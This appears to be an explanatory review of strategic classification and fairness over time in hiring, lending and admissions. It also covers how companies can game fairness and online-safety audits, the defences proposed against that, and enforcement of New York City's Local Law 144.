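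If only the test counts, students do best by cheating. If the test and the homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so students study. They also study at any other weight on the test between one third and two thirds.

Sometimes no choice of weights encourages studying. If an hour of cheating or copying added 5 points, a student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each, get the same scores and have 12 minutes to spare. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an institution can encourage the effort it wants unless people can get equally good features with less effort of another kind. They also prove that if any rule that never penalises a higher score can encourage the desired effort, some weighted sum can too.

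The teacher has to know what an hour of each activity achieves. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that this is knowledge of causes, which ordinary training data may not provide. They define the improvement a rule brings about as

average true outcome after people respond − average true outcome before.

Gaming changes the classifier's prediction but not the true outcome. Suppose a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but not if good engineers just tend to contribute more. The company could see the same correlation between contributions and skill in either case.

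A rule can encourage improvement even when it relies on a feature that doesn't cause the outcome. An exam result doesn't make anyone knowledgeable, but if learning the material is the easiest way to raise it, students will learn. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is as hard as discovering which features cause the outcome. They also cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't raise productivity, so even a plausible guess about causes can be wrong.

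Some responses are neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the writer Virginia Eubanks's concern that families may avoid help they need if a child welfare risk score counts their use of food stamps or public housing against them.

People subject to the same rule can also respond differently. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, gaming is easy but may fail, while improvement is reliable but hard. The people closest to the threshold choose gaming. Those further away may choose improvement, but if it is too hard, everyone who responds chooses gaming. Moving the threshold changes who chooses what, but can't make improvement attractive when improvement is too hard. The institution would then have to make improvement easier, for example by paying for training.

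Repeated decisions favour improvement because it lasts. Suppose gaming takes 1 unit of effort every year and learning takes 3 units once. Someone who applies once will game, but someone who applies every year for five years will save 2 units by learning. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes work by Harris and colleagues showing that an institution can encourage a wider range of good behaviour over repeated rounds than in a single round when improvement carries over and gaming doesn't. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) reports simulations in which people who faced a series of classifiers did better by never gaming than by mixing gaming and improvement at random.

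### Employers' beliefs and workers' training

People have little reason to improve if they expect the institution to overlook it. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury built a model of hiring around this problem in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). As Somerstep and colleagues set it out, each worker decides whether to pay for becoming qualified. The employer sees only an imperfect test result and may set a different standard for each group. If a job is worth w, a worker becomes qualified when the cost is no more than

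w × [P(hired if qualified) − P(hired if unqualified)].

The difference in brackets here is the reward for becoming qualified, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' model it was the gain from imitating qualified people.

This invented example shows how a stereotype can be self-fulfilling. Two groups are identical, a job is worth 1, and workers' costs of becoming qualified are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each group. On the test, 40% of qualified workers clearly pass and 70% of unqualified workers clearly fail. Everyone else gets an unclear result. The employer loses three times as much on a bad hire as it earns on a good one, so it hires people with unclear results only if at least 75% of them are qualified.

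Suppose the employer believes that 70% of Group A and 40% of Group B are qualified. In A, 82% of the unclear results would come from qualified people, so the employer hires everyone in A with an unclear result. Becoming qualified therefore raises an A member's chance of a job from 30% to 100%, and this gain of 70 percentage points leads 70% of A to become qualified. In B, only 57% of the unclear results would come from qualified people, so the employer rejects everyone in B with an unclear result. Becoming qualified raises a B member's chance of a job from zero to only 40%, so 40% of B become qualified. The employer's beliefs about both groups turn out to be correct, but only because they led it to treat the groups differently.

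The employer hires 79% of A and 16% of B. Suppose the law now sets a quota for B, and A is so much larger than B that the employer keeps the same standard for A.

| Quota for Group B | Qualified workers hired | Unqualified workers hired | Share who become qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 58% | 100% | 30% | 70% |
| 79%, at first | 100% | 65% | 35% |
| 79%, in the long run | 100% | 70% | 30% |

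A quota of 58% removes the stereotype. The employer can meet it by hiring everyone in B who doesn't clearly fail, as it already does in A. Becoming qualified is then as worthwhile in B as in A, and 70% of B do so. The employer now hires people with unclear results by choice, taking on 79% of B.

A quota of 79% from the start entrenches the stereotype. The employer still believes that 40% of B are qualified, so it expects only 58% to avoid a clear failure. To fill the quota, it must also hire half of the people who clearly fail. Unqualified workers now have a 65% chance of a job, which leaves so little to gain from training that only 35% become qualified. The employer then has to hire even more of those who clearly fail, and the qualified share of B settles at 30%. Both groups are hired at the same rate, but fewer of B are qualified than before the quota, which gives the employer more reason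 for its low opinion of them.

### What a loan does to the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, leave incentives aside and look at what a loan itself does to a borrower's credit score. In their simulations, the score rises by 75 points if the borrower repays and falls by 150 if the borrower defaults. With a chance p of repayment, the expected change is

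75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is above zero only if p is more than two thirds.

If a bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money only on borrowers with a better than 80% chance of repaying. Borrowers with a 67% to 80% chance would benefit on average from loans that the bank doesn't want to make. Liu and colleagues prove that a bank that maximises profit won't lower a group's average score, as long as the bank's loss from a default, relative to its gain from repayment, is larger than the borrower's.

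The outcome curve plots a group's average change in score against the share of the group that gets loans. Suppose a disadvantaged group has five equal parts, whose members have a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% chance of repaying, and the bank lends to the safest borrowers first.

| Share of the group given loans | Chance of repayment in the last part added | Average change in score across the whole group |
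|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 50% | +4.5 |
| 80% | 30% | −12.0 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to 20% of this group. Suppose it would lend to 80% of a better-off group, and a fairness rule requires the same rate in both. If the bank chooses 40%, the disadvantaged group does better than it would have without the rule. At 60%, the group's average score still rises, but by less than it would have without the rule. At 80%, the rule lowers the group's average score by 12 points. The smaller the disadvantaged group is, the closer the common rate will be to the rate that suits the other group, so a small minority is most at risk.

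Equal true positive rates can also help or harm, and Liu and colleagues show that neither measure is always better for the disadvantaged group. Equal selection rates never reduce lending to a group that the bank would otherwise select less often, but equal true positive rates can. The bank may lend to a smaller share of the disadvantaged group overall, yet reach a larger share of those who would repay than it does in the other group. The rule then requires it to lend to fewer of them.

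Liu and colleagues tested these rules on the American credit scores that Milli and colleagues later used, in a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, equal selection rates lowered Black borrowers' average score, but equal true positive rates and plain profit maximisation didn't. When the bank lost ten times as much, none of the rules lowered the average, because the bank needed a 91% chance of repayment to make money and so lent less to everyone.

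The scores and repayment rates come from real records, but the 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the results depend on them. The model also assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average, so it doesn't count any harm from the refusal. Looking only at averages also misses individual losses. Lending to people with a 70% chance of repaying raises their average score, even though three in ten of them default and lose 150 points.

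If credit scores understate a disadvantaged group's ability to repay, banks lend that group too little, and Liu and colleagues show that a fairness rule is then less likely to do harm. They also suggest lending in a way that directly aims to raise the group's average score, with a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, the best lending rate for the group is 40%, but at that rate the bank's losses on the second fifth of the group cancel its profit on the first. The bank or someone else would have to bear that lost profit. The bank would also have to know how its loans affect borrowers, which is harder to learn than who repays.

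### When the decisions repeat

A single round of lending doesn't show whether gains and losses build up. If a lower score also means a lower chance of repaying, a group that has lost 12 points will have fewer members whom a loan would help, so lending to it at the same rate will do more damage in the next round.

*Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) used simulation to study long-term effects, including in college admissions. *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) cites it as part of the evidence that fairness rules designed for a single decision are inadequate when decisions affect later ones. In Hu and Zhang's own experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, fairness got worse over time both for a model with no fairness constraint and for models with the usual one-off constraints.

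Hu and Zhang propose separating two effects of group membership. The short-term effect is its influence on today's decision, either directly or through features that an institution shouldn't use. The long-term effect is its influence on a later decision through features that earlier decisions have shaped, such as a credit score that fell after an unwise loan. A rule that limits only the short-term effect doesn't address past discrimination, while a rule that limits only the long-term effect allows bias in each decision along the way. A model trained to limit both stayed fair for several rounds. However, training it required a diagram of which variables affect which over time, and if a bank's diagram were wrong, its model would correct for the wrong effects.

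Other models make equal selection rates look much better. Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, describe a vicious cycle in which even a perfect classifier leaves one group with nothing. A fixed number of places goes to the people with the highest scores, who are also the people who would succeed. A group's average score then changes according to

next average = (1 − α) × current average + β × share of the group accepted,

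where α is the part of the score that fades each round and β is how much acceptance adds.

In their example, a group of 100 and a group of 200 compete for 50 places, α is 0.5 and β is 5. Suppose the smaller group's average score is 1.6 and the larger group's is 1.7. The classifier accepts about 15.5% of the smaller group and 17.3% of the larger one, so the larger group gains more, and the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.14 after one round and 0.20 after two. Eventually the smaller group gets no places and its average falls to zero, while the larger group's average settles at 2.5. The classifier satisfies equalized odds while this happens, because it never makes a mistake.

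If the institution must accept one sixth of each group instead, then each round both groups gain the same amount and the gap between them halves. Both averages settle at 1.67. From then on, the top scorers in each group are also the top scorers overall, so the rule is accurate. Until then, the institution loses some accuracy because it passes over higher-scoring members of one group. The total score across all 300 people is 500 in both long-run outcomes, so equality doesn't lower it.

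Hu and Chen reached a similar conclusion in *A short-term intervention for long-term fairness in the labor market* (2018). As Liu and colleagues describe it, requiring employers in a temporary labour market to hire at equal rates provably leads to a fair long-run outcome in the permanent market, where the requirement doesn't apply.

### Why the models disagree

The two models differ mainly in what acceptance does to people who aren't ready for it. In the vicious-cycle model, every acceptance raises the group's average, whoever receives it. In the lending model, a loan that ends in default does twice as much harm as a repaid loan does good. An institution can therefore hurt a group by accepting too many of its members only in the lending model, where a rule that raises the selection rate far enough will do so.

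The vicious-cycle model also includes a harm from rejection that the lending model leaves out. Its scores fade unless acceptances replenish them, so a group that loses places declines. In the lending model, people who don't get loans stay where they are on average.

Whether the number of places is fixed also matters. Paaßen and colleagues keep it fixed, so equal selection rates only move places from one group to another. A bank can make as many loans as it likes, so equalising the rates may lead it to lend to more people in a disadvantaged group than can repay. Neither model lets people decide how much effort to make, as workers do in the hiring example. There, a job did no harm to an unqualified worker, but the higher quota still backfired because it gave workers less reason to train.

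These assumptions suit different decisions. A place on a good training course probably helps most people who get it, and someone repeatedly refused one may fall further behind, much as in the vicious cycle. The lending model better fits a loan the borrower can't afford. Paaßen and colleagues say their model isn't necessarily realistic and is meant to show that context matters. An institution considering equal selection rates would need to find out what happens to the extra people it accepts, particularly those who only just get in.

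### Equal base rates through several skills

The impossibility result says that equal error rates and predictive parity conflict when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. If decisions can change base rates, they might also offer a way around this conflict. Somerstep and colleagues ask whether an institution can make base rates equal and then satisfy all the usual group measures at once, as measured after people have responded.

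In this model, a single hiring threshold can't close the gap between groups. Suppose workers can invest in one skill, but one group starts with less of it or finds it harder to acquire. To close the gap, the employer has to give that group a stronger incentive to invest, which it can only do by setting a different threshold for that group. But equal error rates in this model require the same threshold for everyone.

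The employer has more to adjust when there are several skills. Suppose three skills matter equally for a job, and workers can learn the first two but can't change the third. Both groups start with the same range of skills, which vary independently, but learning takes twice as much effort in Group B as in Group A. The employer scores Group A on the first and third skills, and Group B on the first and second.

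Somerstep and colleagues assume that the cost of learning rises with the square of the amount learned. Under that assumption, members of A raise their first skill by 1 point, while members of B raise their first and second skills by half a point each. Everyone spends the same amount on learning and gains 1 point of total skill, so the two groups end up equally productive. Their scores also have the same average and spread, and predict productivity equally well. Selection rates, error rates and predictive values are therefore equal across the groups.

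Somerstep and colleagues prove that such solutions exist when there are enough skills that people can learn and enough that they can't. The employer uses the first kind to steer workers' effort and the second to adjust error rates without affecting effort. The proof covers groups that differ either in their starting skills or in their learning costs, and a simulation with both differences came close to equality on all the measures. However, the employer has to know how workers will respond, and in the example two people with identical skills can get different scores because they belong to different groups.

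### Equal behaviour through unequal consequences

Penn and Patty reach equal base rates by another route. They assume that the groups' costs will stay unequal and let the institution change what a decision is worth to the person who receives it. They call this value the stakes. It could be the size of a benefit, for example, or of the fine that a person avoids. People choose whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying their taxes in full, and a person complies if the cost is no more than

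stakes × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

This is the condition from the hiring model, with the stakes in place of the value of a job.

In the first stage of their design, the institution equalises error rates. Suppose its test gives a good result to 90% of people in Group A who comply and 20% of those who don't. In Group B, the rates are 80% and 30%. The institution can match B's rates in Group A by giving favourable decisions to a random 87% or so of members with good results and 16% of those with bad ones. Everyone who complies then has the same chance of a favourable decision, but decisions about Group A are less accurate.

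In the second stage, it adjusts the stakes until both groups comply equally often. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, the cost of complying follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in one group and on 1 in the other. People with a negative cost would comply anyway. With the error rates above, people comply if their cost is no more than half the stakes.

| Stakes (A / B) | People who comply (A / B) | Favourable decisions that are right (A / B) |
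|---|---|---|
| 2 / 2 | 84% / 50% | 93% / 73% |
| 2 / 4 | 84% / 84% | 93% / 93% |

Doubling the stakes for B gives the two groups equal error rates and equal predictive values. Penn and Patty prove that an institution can always achieve this without discouraging anyone from complying, if it can set different stakes for each group. The drawback is that the same decision then has different consequences for each group. A favourable decision is worth 2 to a member of A and 4 to a member of B.

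Equal behaviour doesn't always require unequal stakes. Suppose A's costs are more widely spread, with a standard deviation of 2. Stakes of 4 for everyone then lead 84% of each group to comply. But if, in addition, B's costs are centred on −1 instead of 1, the only equal stakes that produce equal compliance are negative, so the institution would have to punish people for complying. Compliance would fall to 16% in both groups, from 50% in A and 84% in B with no incentive. When complying is harder for one group across the whole range of costs, as in the table, equal stakes can't produce equal behaviour.

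Penn and Patty present the design as a proof of what is possible, not as a policy, and they haven't tested it on data. It applies only where people can still change their behaviour, which rules out decisions based on a medical diagnosis or a past crime. They point out that means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income already attach different consequences to the same decision. But those consequences depend on a person's own finances, while the stakes in the two-stage design depend on the person's group. A member of B who finds it easy to comply therefore gets the larger reward, and a member of A who finds it as hard as most members of B do gets the smaller one.

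## How companies adapt to fairness and safety audits

When a regulator announces how it will measure a classifier, the company that owns it can treat people better or change only what the regulator measures. The second response is audit manipulation. It resembles an applicant gaming a classifier, except that the company also runs the system being audited and often supplies the evidence.

### What an auditor can see

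Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, describe a typical fairness audit in three steps:

1. The auditor assembles test cases, such as loan applications from two groups, and sends them to the company.
2. The company returns a decision on each case.
3. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and compares the difference between them with a tolerance.

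That difference, the demographic parity gap, decides whether the company passes. The auditor sees only the test cases and the model's answers, while the company controls the model and knows how it treats ordinary users. The company also usually knows when an audit is under way, because current regulatory practice requires auditors to give notice. If it can recognise the test cases, it can answer them differently from ordinary users' queries, and the auditor could not tell from the answers alone.

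A few different answers can change the result. Suppose a lender accepts 50% of Group A and 32% of Group B, and an auditor who tolerates a gap of 10 points sends 200 cases from each group. The lender would fail by 8 points, but 16 altered answers out of 400 would let it pass. If the auditor sent 350 cases from A and only 50 from B, four would be enough, because each answer about B would then move that group's rate by 2 points. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove that the company must alter at least

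(true gap − tolerance) × number of cases from the smaller group.

According to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, selection rates are the easiest fairness measure to manipulate because they depend only on the decisions, not on whether the decisions are correct.

A company that publishes some of its own records as proof of fairness may not need to alter them. It can choose a set of genuine records in which the gap is small. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this can fool an auditor.

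Public databases have the same weakness. According to Reuters, as Godinot and colleagues retell it, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search its ad library. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads it found. Meta disputes Reuters' reading of its documents. Deleting the ads protected people from those scams, but the regulators' searches no longer showed how many other scam ads were left.

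Other discrepancies are harder to interpret. Researchers found inconsistencies in data Meta gave them through the Social Science One project, and Meta changed Facebook's recommendation algorithm without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation. Either could have misled an auditor. But an honest mistake or a routine product change can look like manipulation from outside, so these cases don't show that Meta meant to deceive anyone.

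### Checking answers against private knowledge

An auditor is more likely to notice altered answers if it already knows roughly what honest ones look like. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that auditors collect their own cases with known correct answers. The auditor then checks whether the fairness gap is small enough and whether the company's answers are right about as often as a good model's would be.

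A lender with a more accurate model can hide more changes from the auditor. Suppose that in the 400-case audit, the auditor expects an honest model to get at most 60 cases wrong. If the lender's real model gets 50 wrong, altering 16 correct answers brings the total to 66, and the auditor catches it. If the real model gets only 40 wrong, the same alterations bring the total to 56, and the lender passes both checks.

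The lender might also alter answers that were wrong. If its real model unfairly rejects qualified members of Group B, the lender can accept them in the audit and keep rejecting people like them in practice. Its answers then look both fairer and more accurate. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. In their model, an auditor whose correct answers show no gap between the groups can never detect a company that alters its answers as little as possible.

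Detection becomes more likely as the gap between groups in the correct answers grows. It is certain when the gap is so large that even the most accurate answers with equal selection rates would be at the limit of what the auditor finds believable. The method therefore works best where an accurate model would fail the fairness test. But a lender that had really given up accuracy to equalise its selection rates could return the same answers as one that was lying. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an honest company's model is always within the range the auditor expects.

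The auditor also has to keep its knowledge secret. If the company knows which sets of answers the auditor would believe, it can pick one that is also fair. At least one must exist, since otherwise the auditor would know the company was unfair without an audit. A public dataset therefore gives no protection once the company works out that the auditor is using it. A company can alter an answer with almost no effort or expense, unlike an applicant changing her features, so only the risk of detection deters the company.

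Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits with two datasets. One contained census records from Minnesota, used to predict who had a job, with groups defined by race. The other contained photographs of celebrities, used to predict attributes such as whether a person was smiling, with groups defined by gender. To alter the answers a model gives the auditor, they used four standard methods for making classifiers fairer. The calculation that repairs a model with the fewest changes also finds the least suspicious way to look fair. The only difference is whether the repaired decisions go to users or only to the auditor.

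The simulated companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, which in most cases was the whole gap. When the researchers increased the auditor's sample from 100 cases to 5,000, the gap a company could hide fell to zero for detecting smiles. Good models perform similarly on this easy task, so the auditor could set a strict limit on errors. In the other three settings, companies could still hide some unfairness even with large samples. Predicting who will repay a loan is probably more like those settings, because even good models make many mistakes at it.

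### Hiding the real questions

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol meant to keep the company from learning which decisions the auditor checks. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The company decides all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a code that commits it to those decisions. The auditor then picks a random sample and looks up the decisions by private information retrieval, which lets it read entries in a database without the owner learning which ones. The auditor sees no more decisions than in an ordinary audit, so the company doesn't have to reveal more about its model.

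The sample also includes some check cases, whose answers the auditor already knows from another source, such as the company's public service. If the company has altered any of these, the auditor catches it. Let m be the number of altered answers among n cases, k the number of check cases, and q the chance that the company fails to recognise a check case. The chance of detection is then

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

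The researchers trained models on real datasets and calculated what would happen if a company tried to hide half its gap. These are four of the seven settings, with 50 check cases and q = 0.8.

| Prediction and groups | Answers altered (ordinary audit / hidden questions) | Chance of detection (ordinary audit / hidden questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 / 156 of 2,778 | 68% / 90% |
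| Reoffending, by gender | 20 of 1,389 / 79 of 2,778 | 44% / 68% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 / 152 of 13,500 | 20% / 36% |
| Hateful tweets, by language | 7 of 18,225 / 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% / 2.8% |

Hiding the questions made the company alter about four times as many answers, but the candidate set was twice as large as the audit sample, so the share of answers altered, which detection depends on, only doubled. The share rose because the company didn't know which cases the auditor would draw. A random sample might show a larger gap than the whole candidate set, so the company left a safety margin. In all seven settings, the number of altered answers matches the number needed to remove the entire gap instead of half of it.

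A company willing to risk failing could leave a smaller margin and alter fewer answers. The theorem behind the calculation gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with high probability, but it doesn't prove that a company making fewer changes would fail. The table therefore shows how much the protocol helps against a very cautious company, and the protocol may help less against others.

Small groups remain a problem. In the tweet data, the smaller group made up about 8% of the candidate set and the gap was less than one percentage point, so the company had to alter very few answers. Godinot and colleagues suggest sampling the groups more evenly. They also recommend a large candidate set that resembles the cases the company handles in practice, because the company knows every case in the set and could treat them more fairly than it treats its real users.

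An auditor could avoid sharing a candidate set by sending encrypted questions that the company's model answers without decrypting them. This would need far more computing power than private retrieval, and often changes to the model. In the researchers' timings, one private retrieval took about a millisecond from a small database and under four seconds from an eight-gigabyte one.

### Proving which model gave the answers

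The digest stops the company from changing its decisions during the audit, but it doesn't prove that those decisions came from the model its users interact with. Some researchers hope to prove this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company show that a statement about its model is true without revealing the model.

Godinot and colleagues review several such methods. One, from 2023, proves that a company trained a decision tree fairly. Another, from 2024, lets outsiders verify an audit without seeing the model or its data. A third, by Franzese and colleagues in 2025, certifies fairness on the data a model receives after deployment. This last method comes closest to what an auditor needs because it covers the decisions real users get. If a proof covered only the test answers, users couldn't tell whether the same model was used on them. Since a company can replace its model the day after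 an audit, it would also have to keep producing proofs for as long as the system was in use.

These methods give strong guarantees, but the company has to help run them, and they can require a lot of computation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the methods had yet to be adopted. An alternative is to run the model on secure hardware, but the auditor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Neither approach helps if the audit measures the wrong thing.

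### Safety scores and equivalent posts

Online-safety rules raise that problem because regulators increasingly treat a single score as evidence of compliance. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, says personalised recommendations are a main way children encounter harmful content. In a 2025 consultation, it recommended that platforms collect safety metrics when they test their recommender systems. The European Commission also treats safety evaluation as part of complying with the Digital Services Act in its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors.

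*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes both documents and points out that such a score gives platforms a target they might game. In its consultation, Ofcom also calls "gaming" a major risk, but it is referring to users who manipulate a recommender's ranking signals, not platforms that game their own safety scores.

Suppose an auditor runs a harm detector on everything a platform recommends and averages the scores, which go from 0 to 1. The same harmful video may exist in several versions, with different captions or thumbnails, and the detector may score one at 0.95 and another at 0.15. A platform that shows the second version more often lowers its average score, even though children still see the same video.

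Burnat and Davidson's remedy, the semantic envelope, has the auditor publish groups of versions it considers equivalent and give every version the highest score in its group. Both versions of the video then score 0.95, so swapping one for the other no longer helps. They prove that no smaller correction would work if equivalent versions must have the same score and no version may score below its original detector score.

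The envelope also limits how much harmful content can pass the audit. Suppose the average score may be no higher than 0.20, and every group of harmful versions has an envelope score of at least 0.85. If a share H of the recommendations is harmful, the average must be at least 0.85 × H, even if everything else scores zero. So

H ≤ 0.20/0.85 = 0.235,

and no more than about 23.5% of the recommendations can be harmful. Without the envelope, the lowest score of any harmful version in the example is 0.10. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.20/0.10 = 2, or 200%, which rules nothing out.

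Burnat and Davidson worked out what a platform would recommend if it wanted as much engagement as possible while staying within the limit.

| Score given to each version | Lowest score of a harmful version | Most harmful content that can pass | Harmful content the platform chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.10 | 200% | 100% |
| The average of its group | 0.475 | 42.1% | 14.6% |
| The highest in its group | 0.85 | 23.5% | 7.4% |

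With the unprotected score, the platform passed the audit while recommending only harmful content. The envelope cut harmful content to 7.4% of recommendations but reduced the platform's engagement by 18%. In 500 randomly generated examples, harmful content fell from 100% to 11.6% on average.

Burnat and Davidson invented the scores and engagement figures in all of these tests, and gave every harmful group at least one version that the detector scored highly. A further test used real sentences from a public set of hate-speech examples, but the scores were still invented. The proof holds however a platform behaves, as long as the proof's assumptions are true. The tests don't show how often real platforms could exploit an unprotected score, or whether any of them do.

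One of those assumptions is that the detector recognises at least one version of everything harmful. If the highest score in some harmful group is only 0.05, the limit becomes 0.20/0.05, or 400%. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such groups separately until the detector improves.

The auditor must also judge correctly which versions are equivalent. If it wrongly labels even one harmful version as harmless, the platform can recommend mostly that one, so high average agreement among the people who label the content isn't enough. Mistakes in the other direction count against harmless posts. If an auditor grouped the two descriptions of an unmade bed from the dialect tests by Kim and colleagues, the envelope would give the standard English version the same high score as the African American English one, and the platform would have a reason to recommend neither.

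The envelope covers only swaps among versions that the auditor has already grouped. Burnat and Davidson leave out platforms that create new versions, evade the detector in other ways or lobby for a weaker audit.

### How employers responded to Local Law 144

All these defences assume that an audit takes place. New York City's experience with Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, shows that it may not. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to make companies carry out and publish bias audits of commercial products. Employers must get a yearly audit from an independent auditor, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use such a tool. None of these duties sets a minimum impact ratio, so an employer with a poor result can comply by publishing it.

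Few employers have published audits. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit and had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024, sixteen months after the city began enforcing the law. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, roughly ten, had one.

That figure isn't a compliance rate, because an employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, or might use one in a way the law doesn't cover. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, while the final law covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Employers have broad discretion to decide whether their tools do this, and some say theirs don't.

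The city's rules define the phrase narrowly. DLA Piper explains that the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Suppose two employers buy the same screening software. One interviews whoever scores highest, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's rating and never lets it overrule anyone, so it doesn't need one, even though the software may favour the same group at both companies.

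An employer that changes how it uses a tool to avoid an audit is responding strategically to the law without breaking it, while one that uses a covered tool and posts no audit is breaking the law. Neither is manipulating an audit, which would mean producing a result that misrepresents how the tool treats people. Outsiders can't tell the two employers apart, because neither has an audit on its website. Better audit methods wouldn't help in either case. The city would need a broader definition of covered tools to reach the first employer and inspections to catch the second.

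Some companies also fail to provide data they have promised or are required to share. On this point, Godinot and colleagues cite the European Commission's 2025 fine of €120 million against the social network X under the Digital Services Act.

In a December 2025 audit, the State Comptroller blamed the city's ineffective enforcement partly on weak inspections. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. DLA Piper's account doesn't suggest that anyone falsified results.

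The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Even a working hotline might not have produced many complaints, because a rejected applicant can't easily tell that an employer used a tool without auditing it. Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the system often relies on employers to identify themselves, and that breaches may be found only through structured reviews.

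The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration would let officials see how an employer uses a score, which a posted summary doesn't show. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that has ignored the law could owe a large sum if the city starts to investigate. Cunningham and Witt warned employers in August 2026 not to assume that little visible enforcement means low risk.

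By late 2026 the department had become more assertive generally. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that its commissioner, Samuel Levine, set out a strategy emphasising enforcement of existing laws against technology companies. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools along with their pricing models and chatbots. These changes make stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely but don't show that employers have started to comply.

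Illinois and Connecticut regulate employers' use of AI without requiring bias audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not they have carried out an audit, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires employers to tell applicants about automated tools, and courts may consider any evidence of testing in discrimination cases. Employers in these states have no mandatory audit score to manipulate, but regulators and applicants will have fewer published figures to help them spot discrimination.

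## Training classifiers that expect people to respond

A better audit can show that a classifier treats groups unequally, but the institution still has to find one that will treat them better once people know about it. Ordinary training picks the classifier that does best on past records. Several newer methods predict how people would respond to each possible classifier and pick the one that would do best after they respond. These methods differ in what they are designed to equalise between groups and in how much the institution has to know about the people it judges.

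### Predicting the response during training

The simplest version aims only for accuracy. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, consider a rule that pays people according to their behaviour. Let x be what a person would do if nothing depended on it, and β the weight the rule gives to that behaviour. If changing the behaviour by Δ costs ½cΔ², the person's best response is to change it by β/c. The institution wants its payment to be close to some ideal amount y, so it chooses α and β to minimise the average of

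(y − α − β(x + β/c))².

Ordinary training leaves out the β/c.

If everybody found the behaviour equally easy to fake, leaving it out would do little harm, because the institution could subtract the same amount from everyone. The damage comes from differences between people. Suppose the ideal payment equals x, which has a variance of 1, and ease of faking (1/c) also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to x. With the best α, the average squared error is then

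(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first part of the error comes from giving real differences too little weight, and the second comes from gaming. Ordinary training sets the weight β to 1, which gives an error of 0 on the old records but 1 in use. A weight of 0.59 gives the lowest error in use, 0.29. Repeated retraining would settle at a weight of 0.68, with an error of 0.32, because each round treats the latest behaviour as fixed.

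The method may put more weight, rather than less, on behaviour that is easy to fake. This can happen when the people who can fake it most easily are also the ones the institution wants to reward, because faking then helps identify them. The extra weight improves accuracy, but it could also favour a group simply because its members find faking easier.

### A field experiment in Kenya

To use this method, an institution has to know how much each behaviour would change. Björkegren and colleagues measured this with 1,557 smartphone owners recruited in Nairobi. They built an app modelled on Kenya's digital credit services, which use people's phone activity to decide how much to lend them. Gaming was already a problem for these services. The paper cites a news report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules, then took $30,000 in a day.

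Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people for their phone use instead. In some weeks the payment didn't depend on behaviour, which showed what people normally did. In other weeks the app offered money for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. This showed how much people would change each behaviour for a given reward.

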